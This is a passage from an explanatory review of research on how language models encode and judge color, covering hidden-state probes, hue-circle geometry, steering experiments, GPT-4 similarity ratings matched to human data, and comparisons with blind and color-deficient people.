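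The results also changed when the researchers used only the last token of each description. Qwen's highest value, again at layer 0, rose from 0.19 to 0.23. The vector at that layer is the table entry for the final word or word piece, which in "dark green" is the color word. But Gemma 2 2B and Mistral scored below 0.04 on the same test, and Loyola and colleagues regard the method as unstable.

To test whether the alignment matters, the researchers trained linear probes on tasks such as telling warm colors from cool ones. Mistral reached 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 6, Llama 95.0 percent at layer 4 and Qwen 90.8 percent at layer 2 (chance is 50 percent). In the matched samples, alignment was highest at layer 0 in all three models, which does not fit the researchers' claim that accuracy is highest exactly where alignment is.

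Their best-known example of a link is a correlation of 0.70 between CKA and warm–cool accuracy across the layers of Llama (p = 0.035). For a correlation of that size, the p-value implies that they tested only about nine layers. Of the 120 correlations they computed between alignment measures and task accuracy, 15 (12.5 percent) were significant. Chance alone would produce about six, and neighboring layers are so similar that there are fewer independent data points than the tests assume. This is weak support for the claim that alignment with CIELAB predicts how well a model does color tasks.

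### A small part of a large representation

High probe accuracy and low CKA are compatible. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent dimensions that vary equally, and three of them are exactly lightness, red–green and blue–yellow. With enough data, a probe uses those three to predict every color perfectly. But the distance between two embeddings depends on all 100 dimensions, and the other 97 have nothing to do with color. The correlation between squared distances in the embedding and squared distances in color is therefore √(3/100), or 0.17. The simplest form of CKA is also 0.17. The embedding contains all the color information, yet its score is slightly lower than the peaks that Loyola and colleagues found.

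Their 2023 data contain a hint of this. With BERT, a linear map to color scored 0.401 on invented names that contained a color word and 0.381 on names that did not. That gap is much smaller than the fourfold difference in CKA. A linear map can learn to map "banana" to yellow even if the model places bananas and lemons close together mostly for other reasons. The datasets, models and scales differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

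Abdou and colleagues estimated how many of the embeddings' dimensions encode color. About ten dimensions explained 40% of the variance in the chips' colors, and 30 to 40 dimensions explained 70%, nearly as much as the full embeddings did. But the study used only 18 words, and almost any 18 dimensions are enough to tell that many words apart, so the result cannot show that certain dimensions are dedicated to color.

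Some of the decline toward the output may also occur because a few dimensions dominate a layer's variation and mask color information that is still there. Loyola and colleagues measured how evenly each layer's variation is spread over its dimensions. In layers where a few dimensions dominate, both the match with CIELAB and the agreement between languages were low. But probe accuracy also fell in the later layers, so color does become harder to read out.

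### The hue circle and its origin

Other researchers have isolated the color part before looking at its shape. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used a text-embedding model from OpenAI that outputs 3,072 numbers. Their prompts stated an object's color, using color names from an online survey, and asked what color the object was. They left out dull colors, very bright colors, and names that did not clearly refer to a color. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

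In the first three components, the names formed a loop in the order of the color wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. The method has no access to the colors themselves, so it cannot have imposed this order in the way a fitted probe might. Distances along the loop matched differences in hue less well. Modell and colleagues call this match only "weakly plausible" for colors, and it required dropping all but the first few components. The remaining components were often structured too, presumably because color words differ in many ways besides color.

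Word co-occurrence could produce such a loop. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the fact that simple word-embedding models learn the main patterns in a table of how often words occur together. Suppose the words lie evenly spaced around a circle and the co-occurrence of any two depends only on the distance between them. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the main patterns in such a table are sines and cosines. A word at angle θ gets the coordinates

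(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

When a₁ is the largest of these amplitudes, the first two coordinates trace a circle and the others add ripples to it. a₁ is the largest if co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance.

The researchers confirmed this for the months of the year, both in simple word embeddings and in a large language model. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words, such as those for seasonal things, also varies with the time of year. They give the color wheel as another example of a circular concept. By the same reasoning, words like "sunset" and "ripe" could help arrange the color words even if no sentence compared two colors.

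This helps explain why fastText comes so close to the language models. Colors should fit the theory less well than months do, because color words are not evenly spaced and some dissimilar colors, such as those on flags, often appear together.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a fuller arrangement inside Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 19 of 32, colors lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. No small set of features captured a whole surface of this kind, because each feature tended to cover only a patch, and many overlapped. But when the researchers grouped features by whether they tended to switch on together or exclude one another, the color features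 formed their own group, although the grouping method had no information about color.

A more flexible probe could show what this part of the representation stores best. An ordinary probe tests only for quantities a researcher has chosen, such as L\*, a\* and b\*. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a probe that also learns which functions of a quantity are easiest to read from the hidden states. The paper found that in Llama 2 7B, linear functions could approximately separate decades and many US states, and that some features were represented more precisely than the dates or coordinates themselves. The same method could show whether a model stores smooth color coordinates more precisely than the categories that color words create.

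### Does the model use the arrangement?

To test whether a model uses such an arrangement, researchers can steer it by replacing the hidden state at some layer with one they choose and letting the model continue from there. Bhalla and colleagues did this in Llama. They computed the average hidden state for each of several colors, then moved step by step from one average to another while the model did a task such as naming the color of a hex code. Its answers changed smoothly and predictably. This is evidence that Llama uses the color part of its hidden states, but not that it uses the distances between colors.

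Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran a more thorough test on the same model with weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a curve through the average hidden states and compared moving along it with moving in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the items in order, such as Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, while on the straight line, probability jumped between items that are not neighbors. Distances along the curve also tracked how much the model's natural answers differed, with a correlation of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other three. The correlations for straight-line distances were lower, from 0.36 to 0.89.

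The same experiment would be useful with color because both routes pass through colors that have names. A straight line between two weekdays on opposite sides of the circle passes through states that stand for no day, but a straight line from red to green passes through the middle of the hue circle, where gray lies in CIELAB. The path around the edge runs through orange and yellow. If the model's color space is organized like ours, each route should produce its own sequence of names.

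Smooth changes under steering may not show that a model stores a continuous arrangement. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reexamined the circle of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Steering around the circle at an early layer changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The output changed smoothly only when they steered close to it. None of the inputs they tried produced hidden states in the gaps between days. Times of day shifted the hidden states by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary text fell into seven clusters. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

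The same could be true of Llama's colors. If steering from green to blue gradually shifts probability from one word to the other, the model may represent turquoise on the way, or it may just be mixing two answers. Colors suit this test better than weekdays because intermediate colors exist and have names and hex codes. Researchers could check whether the hidden states for intermediate hex codes lie between those for green and blue, and whether a model steered halfway treats the color as closer to turquoise than to green or blue.

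A model could arrange hues continuously and still group them by name. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that models that take images as well as text store hues in a continuous loop, in which the ones people call green bunch together. Similar bunching in a text-only model would suggest that color names have shaped the distances it stores between hues.

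## Do models judge color similarity as people do?

Studies of hidden states find color information in text-only models, but only a weak match between whole embeddings and CIELAB. Researchers have also asked models about colors directly, usually giving the colors as codes. The models' answers agree with people's answers much better than the embeddings agree with CIELAB.

### Color names from a few examples

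In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model that has seen the names of some colors can work out the names of others. They used 367 named colors and five text-only OpenAI models: GPT-3 and four sizes of its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2. The prompt listed 60 to 70 colors, each as an RGB code such as (255, 0, 0) followed by a name, and ended with the code of a new color, which the model had to name.

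Tables of color codes are common on the web, so a model might just recall the answers. To control for this, the researchers rotated the whole set of colors by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which gives each name a new code. A quarter turn about the red axis, for example, can move "green" to the code for cyan and "cyan" to the code for blue. The distances between colors stay the same, but the pairs of code and name no longer match those on the web. Another control assigned the names to the codes at random, which also scrambles the distances between named colors.

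They also varied how far the model had to generalize. In the easier version, the examples were a random sample of all the colors. In the harder one, the prompt gave the six primary and secondary colors, but the other 57 examples all came from the region around a single color, such as red, and the model had to name colors elsewhere. GPT-3's first answer was right this often:

| Examples in the prompt | Original codes | Rotated codes | Random names |
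|---|---|---|---|
| From all regions | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| Mostly from one region | 23% | 21% | 11% |

With no examples, GPT-3 gave the right name for only 7.3 percent of the codes. In the harder version, none of the GPT-2 models got above 11 percent.

Rotation made little difference to GPT-3's performance, so the model was not just recalling pairs of color codes and names. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, counts this among the evidence that language models are more than lookup tables. However, rotation leaves each color's neighbors in place, so a model could do fairly well with or without rotation by copying the name of the example with the nearest code. The scoring rewarded this, because any part of the full name counted as correct, such as "green" for "dark green".

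When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3 still scored 19 percent in the harder version with the original codes and 20 percent with the rotated ones. Copying could not produce a name that was missing from the prompt, so this is better evidence that GPT-3 used relations among the colors. But it also scored 8 percent with random names, when it should have scored close to zero because the codes give no clue to the answer. Perhaps this was because some of the test colors were also among the examples.

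When GPT-3 named the wrong color, its answer was on average 96 units from the correct one in RGB space, compared with 175 for a color name picked at random.

### Rating pairs of colors

Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how similar pairs of colors are. They compared the answers with ratings that Gösta Ekman published in 1954 for 14 colors, which make 91 pairs. The colors' wavelengths ranged from 434 nanometers (violet) to 674 (red).

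Marjieh and colleagues give the full prompt in their preprint. It begins by stating that people described pairs of colors using hex codes. It asks for a similarity between 0 and 1 and includes three pairs with people's ratings, which are 0.76 for two oranges, 0.45 for a yellowish and a bluish green, and 0.02 for red and sky blue. The researchers collected ten answers for each pair and averaged them.

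GPT-4's averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the human ratings (0.89 in the preprint), and all three models scored above 0.6. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a plane so that the distances between them fit the ratings as closely as possible. GPT-4's ratings produced the familiar color wheel, and did so again when the prompt gave the colors as CIELAB coordinates. The researchers had added nine intermediate colors to make the wheel fuller. Ekman's participants never rated those colors, so the wheel shows how GPT-4 arranges colors but not how closely its placement of each one matches people's.

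Any map that shows colors as points also assumes that similarity behaves like distance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that human similarity judgments break the rules of distance. For instance, people may judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A, which no arrangement of points can reproduce because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

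The correlation of 0.84 has limits as evidence. Ekman's ratings are well known and were reproduced in later work, so they may have been in the training text. Hex codes only approximate light of a single wavelength, which screens cannot produce. The 14 colors also differ mainly in hue, so the comparison barely tests lightness or saturation.

### Did training on images help GPT-4?

Of the three models, only GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text. Its lead over the other models was about the same for color (0.15) as for musical pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and spoken consonants (0.14). If the images had taught it about color in particular, its lead should have been larger for color. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did better because of richer training on text.

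This comparison is indirect. It assumes that better training on text would help equally in every domain. If text helped less with color, images could have made up the difference. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from images, but OpenAI's models also differed in many other ways.

Showing GPT-4 the colors as image patches did not help either. Its ratings matched people's slightly less closely than when it was given hex codes. But the image version had no worked examples and only one answer per pair, so the result may understate how well GPT-4 could judge color similarity from images.

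Another control replaced each color with words that people associate with it. Seventeen people in Britain looked at the 14 color patches, suggested descriptive tags and rated one another's suggestions. GPT-4 then rated how similar two lists of tags were, without seeing any color code or image. Its ratings correlated at 0.53 with people's ratings of how similar the colors were. Associations carry some of the information, though much less than codes or standard color names do.

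### Matching colors without labels

These correlations, like RSA, require knowing which color is which in both sets of ratings. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used a harder test, called unsupervised alignment, in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They removed the labels and tried to work out which color was which from the distances alone.

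Suppose people rate how different three colors are, and we scale their ratings so that the largest is 1. Red and orange are 0.2 apart, red and blue are 0.7 apart, and orange and blue are 1.0 apart. A model has rated the same three colors, but we don't know which is which, so we call them X, Y and Z. In its ratings, X and Y are 1.0 apart, X and Z are 0.3 apart, and Y and Z are 0.8 apart.

There are six ways to match the colors. For each, we take the difference between people's distance and the model's for every pair, square it and add up the three results:

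| Red | Orange | Blue | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | X | Y | 0.02 |
| X | Z | Y | 0.14 |
| Z | Y | X | 0.52 |
| X | Y | Z | 0.84 |
| Y | Z | X | 0.94 |
| Y | X | Z | 1.14 |

The first matching fits best. We look up the labels only after choosing it. If X is orange, Y is blue and Z is red, the matching rate is 100 percent.

This works because the three distances are unequal. If they were all the same, every matching would fit equally well. Similarly, if hues were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, rotating the circle to move each hue onto another would leave the distances unchanged, so nobody could tell red from green by distances alone. Matching is possible because color space is uneven, and that unevenness may also help explain where languages draw their color boundaries.

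With 93 colors, the number of possible matchings has 145 digits, so Kawakita and colleagues could not try them all. They used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which allows a color to be split among several partners during the search. The method minimizes

Σ [D(i,j) − D′(k,l)]² Γ(i,k) Γ(j,l)

where the sum runs over all colors i and j in people's table and all colors k and l in the model's. D and D′ are the two tables of distances, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Γ(i,k) is the weight with which the method matches color i to color k. A large difference between two distances adds a lot to the sum only if the method gives both matches a large weight.

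The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from random weights and adjust them little by little to reduce the sum. A bonus for spreading the weights, whose size is set by a number ε, makes the search easier.
2. Repeat this 500 times with different starting weights and values of ε, because a search can get stuck in a poor solution that no small change improves.
3. Keep the solution with the smallest sum, leaving out the bonus.
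4. Bring back the labels and count a color as matched if its largest weight goes to the same color in the other table.

The first three steps do not use the labels, so the researchers could not have picked the solution that happened to match the most colors.

### The results for 93 colors

In an online experiment, 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red–green color deficiency rated pairs of colors from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged the ratings within each group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received hex codes and the same scale, without any worked examples. Each model rated every pair five times.

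For comparison, Kawakita and colleagues also calculated distances from the color codes. One table used straight-line distance in RGB. The other, which they label LAB, used the CIEDE2000 formula on CIELAB coordinates. The correlations here are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the distances. Everything in the table is a comparison with people who have typical color vision:

| Source of the distances | Correlation | Colors matched | Matching rate |
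|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB (CIEDE2000) | 0.71 | 4 of 93 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green deficiency | 0.57 | 7 of 93 | 7.5% |
| Chance | 0 | 1 of 93 | 1.1% |

GPT-4 was by far the best at matching colors, although its correlation was only slightly higher than CIELAB's. GPT-3.5 matched only six more colors than RGB did, but its errors were smaller because it placed most colors near their correct partners. CIELAB rarely placed colors even near their correct partners.

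GPT-4's color similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with those of people with red–green deficiency, but the method matched only one color between the two sets. This suggests that the method does not match just any two reasonable color spaces, and that GPT-4's answers fit typical color vision in particular.

### Why a high correlation can hide a failed match

Most pairs in a large set of colors are easy to judge because the two colors come from different families. If 90 colors fall into nine families of ten, such as reds, greens and blues, only 405 of the 4,005 pairs are within a family. A model that placed the families correctly but scrambled the colors inside them would still get roughly the right distance for nine pairs in ten. Its distances would correlate highly with people's, but using them to match its colors to people's would work little better than guessing which red was which.

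A distortion in one part of the space can have the same effect. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025), by the same group of researchers, used the method to compare people with one another. People with red–green deficiency placed reds and greens close together but arranged the other colors much as everyone else did. That difference was probably enough to make the matching fail. The researchers also simulated pairs of tables with correlations of about 0.7, and the matching rates ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

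But a low matching rate can exaggerate a difference. The method keeps only the best solution, and when an arrangement is nearly symmetrical, a small change can make a rotated or mirrored matching fit slightly better than the correct one, so that almost every color counts as wrong. CIELAB's 4.3 percent therefore does not mean that it is twenty times worse than GPT-4. Readers can best interpret the matching rate alongside the correlation and the pattern of errors.

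### What the failed match says about CIELAB

These results suggest that CIELAB, the usual stand-in for human judgment, gets the broad layout of colors right but not the position of each color relative to the rest, even with the CIEDE2000 correction. This is not surprising, since CIEDE2000 is meant for small color differences and most of the 4,278 pairs here are much farther apart.

Part of the failure may come from the rating scale. Ratings from both people and GPT-4 stop at 7, while CIEDE2000 differences have no such ceiling. This would not matter if CIEDE2000 ordered all the pairs as people did, because the correct matching would always have the smallest sum. But with a correlation of 0.71, the order differs for many pairs, so the sizes of the distances affect which matching has the smallest sum. Researchers could check this by fitting a curve that converts CIEDE2000 differences into ratings,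 then repeating the matching.

The result also suggests that GPT-4 did not simply calculate its answers from the color codes. If it had converted the codes to CIELAB and applied the standard formula, it should have matched people about as badly as the formula does. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that neither GPT model's ratings simply reflect RGB or CIELAB distances. GPT-4 could still have calculated distances and then corrected them for how people use the scale, but that correction would require knowledge of human judgments.

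### Is GPT-4 closer to people than people are to one another?

In the 2025 study, Kawakita and colleagues drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical color vision and matched one group's colors to the other's. They did this 20 times, and on average 51 percent of the colors matched correctly. The correct color was among the three best candidates 83 percent of the time and the five best 94 percent of the time. Taken at face value, GPT-4's 91.4 percent is much higher than the 51 percent agreement between the human groups.

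The comparison is unfair to people because their ratings were much noisier. Each person rated at most 162 pairs, so a group of 128 supplied fewer than five ratings per pair on average. GPT-4's figure comes from a comparison with all 426 people, who supplied up to three times as many ratings per pair, and GPT-4 rated every pair five times. The researchers also processed the ratings differently in the two studies. Comparing GPT-4 with the same groups of 128 would be fairer.

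The human figures show that perfect matching is too strict a standard, but they cover only groups. The researchers estimate that matching one individual with another would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, so it is unknown whether GPT-4's answers fall within the normal range of individual differences.

### What these models had learned from

GPT-4 was not a text-only model, so its matching rate of 91.4 percent does not show how much a model can learn about color from text. GPT-3.5, which was text-only, had a rate of 11.8 percent. The gap could be due to images, GPT-4's larger size, or better training text. When Kawakita and colleagues showed color patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes. That fits the earlier finding that codes work at least as well as images, but it doesn't show where GPT-4's knowledge came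 from.

The researchers suggest that a shared language may also have contributed to the match, because the participants came from an English-speaking region and the models probably learned mostly from English text. They say tests with other languages could show how much it contributed. They had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, so they leave open whether it represents colors internally as people do.

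### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 in this experiment date from 2023, several model generations ago, and nobody appears to have repeated the 93-color test on a current model. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) mentions a related comparison of sixteen networks, which it attributes to Wickramanayaka and Oizumi. In that comparison, CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, came closest to people's similarity judgments.

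*Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested finer color differences in eight multimodal models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task was to order pairs of colors by their CIEDE2000 difference. The models often got coarse judgments of white balance right but were weak on some fine color differences. Their answers were compared with a formula rather than with people's answers, but the formula is meant for small differences.

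*Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* reports a more favorable result for Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model. Over more than 68,000 trials, CIEDE2000 was better than distances between raw pixel values at predicting which colors the models could tell apart. The two findings are compatible, because a model's errors can follow the human pattern even if it makes too many of them.

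The 93-color test would be easy to repeat, since one full set of ratings takes only 4,278 answers. But the human ratings are now public, and a current model's training data may include them. A convincing repetition would need ratings of new colors from new participants.

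## What can be learned about color without seeing it?

People who are blind from birth learn about color from language, as text-only models do. People with red–green color deficiency use the words "red" and "green" for colors they can hardly tell apart. Both groups are useful comparisons because researchers know which visual experience they lack, whereas outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model learned from.

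### Color names and color samples

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked adults to rank all pairs of nine hue names by similarity. Some participants had typical color vision, some had one of three kinds of color blindness, and some had been blind from birth. The sighted participants, including those with color blindness, also ranked the pairs while looking at the colors.

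Everyone with any color vision produced the familiar color circle when given only the names. When they looked at the colors, people with typical vision produced the same circle, but for color-deficient people it collapsed along the red–green dimension. A color-deficient person could therefore treat red and green as far apart when given their names but close together when looking at them.

A simplified circle shows what the collapse does to similarity. Put yellow at the top, blue at the bottom, red on the right and green on the left, each one unit from the center, and then squeeze the circle to a fifth of its width:

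| Pair | Distance in the full circle | Distance in the squeezed circle |
|---|---|---|
| red–green | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| yellow–blue | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| red–yellow | 1.41 | 1.02 |

A person with red–green deficiency would judge the word "red" to be closer to "yellow" than to "green", as in the full color circle, but a red sample to be closer to green, as in the squeezed one. The simplest explanation is that such people learn how the words relate from other speakers, most of whom see the full circle. Red–green deficiency affects about 8 percent of men and 0.6 percent of women of European descent, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*. In the 93-color experiment, the participants with this deficiency rated color patches, and they might have matched everyone else if they had rated names instead.

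One of Shepard and Cooper's participants had a rare condition in which only the rods of the eye work, so this person saw the world in shades of gray. Their ranking of the names was still roughly like that of people with typical vision. The rankings of the totally blind participants all fell outside the typical range, though some resembled those of color-deficient people. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can learn the arrangement of hue names without seeing hues, and that some sight helps. Even in shades of gray, a person can see that things called yellow are usually lighter than things called blue.

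### How much blind people agree with sighted people

Other studies found that blind people's color judgments were closer to those of sighted people. In 1978 Gloria Marmor had people rank 36 pairs of color words. According to *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* in The American Scholar, those blind since infancy tended to swap gold with yellow and purple with violet, and they varied more than the others, but their color wheels were very similar to those of sighted people. In 2018 Saysani and colleagues also found an arrangement like the color wheel in blind adults' similarity ratings.

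In 2021, the same group had 12 blind and 20 sighted English speakers rate nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold–hot and calm–angry. Some blind participants gave ratings very similar to those of sighted people, but others did not. The blind participants also agreed less with one another than the sighted participants did (intraclass correlations of 0.35 and 0.49, respectively). Averaging ratings can therefore make blind people's knowledge look more uniform than it is.

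Blind people also share some, but not all, of sighted people's associations between color and the other senses. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match tones to color names. Blind people answered much as sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green.

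### How word statistics link blue with cold

van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, looked for the source of such associations in word embeddings. They subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and measured how closely each color word pointed in the resulting direction:

score(blue) = cos(hot − cold, blue)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (−1, 1). Subtracting cold from hot gives (4, 0). If "red" is (2, 1), its cosine with (4, 0) is 0.89, which places it toward hot. If "blue" is (−1, 2), its cosine is −0.45, which places it toward cold. The embeddings in this study work the same way but have 300 numbers per word.

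The researchers used these scores to predict the 2021 ratings. With embeddings trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the score predicted a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. Word statistics predicted sighted people's ratings better even though blind people can learn about color only through language. This may be because most writers can see and because blind people's ratings vary more.

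Fiction predicted the ratings better than a collection of web text about ten times larger. The researchers suggest this is because fiction has more idioms such as "turning green with jealousy". Yet among 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the fiction-based scores.

To see which sentences mattered, van Paridon and colleagues deleted some and trained the embeddings again. Deleting every sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives made no real difference. They then asked students to name things that fit a color and an adjective, such as something red and fast, and deleted every sentence that contained any of the 242 most common answers. After that, the scores predicted the ratings much less well. Embeddings may link white with cold, for example, through words like "snow". They did not delete an equal number of random sentences for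 comparison, so part of the drop may be due to having less text. But the result fits the finding that embeddings still arrange the months in a circle when the training text has no sentence that mentions two months.

### The colors of animals and objects

Blind people know much less about which things have which colors. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and color. They also measured how consistently sighted people described their groups, as the chance that two descriptions used the same word:

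| Property | Consistency of sighted people's words | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Color | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The blind participants knew less about animals' color than about any other aspect of their appearance, even though color is the easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering descriptions. For instance, 55 percent of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as other fish do, while most sighted participants said skin. This kind of inference works poorly for color, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

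Blind people also rely less on the object colors they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colors of fruits and vegetables correctly but did not use color when sorting them into groups. Brain scans suggest that blind people may also store color differently. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza, quoted in the Harvard Gazette (2019), found that in people born blind, "red" produced responses in the same brain areas as "justice".

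A 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues showed that knowing an object's color is different from understanding why it has one. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the 20 blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with practically all of the 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to have the same color, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power. The participants could not have read what color those objects usually are, so they must have applied a general understanding of what color is for. *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (Indiana Public Media, 2022) reports that blind people could give a coherent explanation for an object's color even when they had the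 color wrong, as with polar bears.

In a similar task, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 objects was likely to have. Having many colors serves a purpose for half of the objects, such as fruit candies, but not for the other half, such as mild painkillers, which were similar in shape. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the first half. The average correlation with a reference group of sighted people was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's correlation with each group was 0.50.

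The researchers also took the difference within each pair, for example the number of colors for candies minus the number for painkillers. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not significantly with those of sighted people (0.23). This suggests that the model's errors resemble those of people who learned about color from language, although 30 pairs are too few to be sure. Hauptman and colleagues describe this GPT-4 as trained only on text, but it may only have been limited to text input.

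GPT-4 may understand the purposes of color, or it may reproduce what people have written. Its explanations are a poor guide to which is true. When asked about the colors of an instruction manual, for example, it copied the way sighted people talk about their experience, answering that "most I've seen" have a base color, an accent color and black text.

### Why text gets bananas wrong

People tend to mention a color when it is unusual, and in 2021 Paik and colleagues found that this reporting bias makes text an inaccurate record of the typical colors of objects. Suppose 95 of 100 bananas are yellow and five are green. If writers mention the color of 2 percent of the yellow ones and 60 percent of the green ones, the text will contain 1.9 mentions of yellow bananas for every 3 of green ones. A model that only counted mentions would estimate that 61 percent of bananas are green.

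Smaller models do sometimes make this mistake, giving unusual colors such as green for bananas, according to *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), which Hauptman and colleagues cite. GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. With enough text, a model can learn the usual color from the rarer sentences that state it, or learn that "green banana" implies an exception. Blind people hear far less language than a large model reads, so reporting bias may also help explain why they know so little about animal colors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about those colors less.

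### Which colors go with which ideas

People associate colors with ideas as well as objects, and GPT-4 predicts many of these associations. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, compared its ratings with those of several hundred students for 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice", each paired with 71 colors. They calculated a correlation across the 71 colors for each concept and averaged the results:

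| Ratings compared with people's | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, hex codes | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, hex codes, ten ratings averaged | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 with image input, color patches | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 with image input, patches and hex codes | 0.80 |
| Other people (one half of the group against the other) | 0.93 |

The correlations for individual concepts varied widely around the average. With hex codes and a single rating, they ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. GPT-4 did well when people linked a concept to a few particular colors and badly when they spread their ratings over many. Once the researchers took this into account, it made no significant difference whether the concept was abstract. For example, people linked the abstract concept "love" to particular colors but spread their ratings more widely for "bird", which is concrete.

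GPT-4's color associations were good enough to use in designing charts. Mukherjee and colleagues chose colors for bar charts from GPT-4's ratings and asked 93 people to match four concepts to four unlabeled bars. The participants got 81 percent right, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. An earlier group got 66 percent right with colors chosen from human ratings. Different people took the two tests, years apart, so it is too early to conclude that GPT-4's ratings lead to better color choices than human ratings do.

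To see whether images help, Mukherjee and colleagues also tested two small Qwen models of the same size. The text-only model averaged about 0.4 and the multimodal one 0.50. The researchers attribute the difference to the combination of text and images. But the multimodal model also received color patches in the prompt, so the gain could come from better input instead of better training. Giving both models only hex codes would show whether the training itself helps.

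### Metaphors and the limits of names

New metaphors test whether a model can go beyond the associations it has read. *Statistical or Embodied?* (Nadler et al., 2025) compared color-seeing people, colorblind people, painters and GPT models. The models had trouble explaining new color metaphors and inverting their own associations. According to Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, ChatGPT understood a "very pink party" better than a "burgundy meeting". Pink has many established associations in text, while burgundy has few, so a reader has to work out what its darkness or closeness to red might suggest about a meeting. Newer models may do better, and failure need not come from a lack of sight, since a model could know how burgundy relates to red and still fail to apply this to a mood.

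Using color words successfully thus requires extensive exposure to how sighted people use them, but not seeing the colors. A text-only model can take only the part of Shepard and Cooper's experiment that uses names. Hex codes do not get around this limit, because they are also names, though more exact and systematic. A color-deficient person who knows the notation can work out that #FF0000 is pure red and #00FF00 is pure green, and rate them as very different, even if the two colors look similar to that person on the screen.

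## Do models name colors as speakers do?

A naming test checks where the boundaries between color words fall. A model may correctly represent which colors are alike and still put those boundaries in the wrong place. In the usual version, a model names every chip on the World Color Survey grid, choosing from a fixed list of words, and researchers compare the resulting map with one based on speakers' answers.

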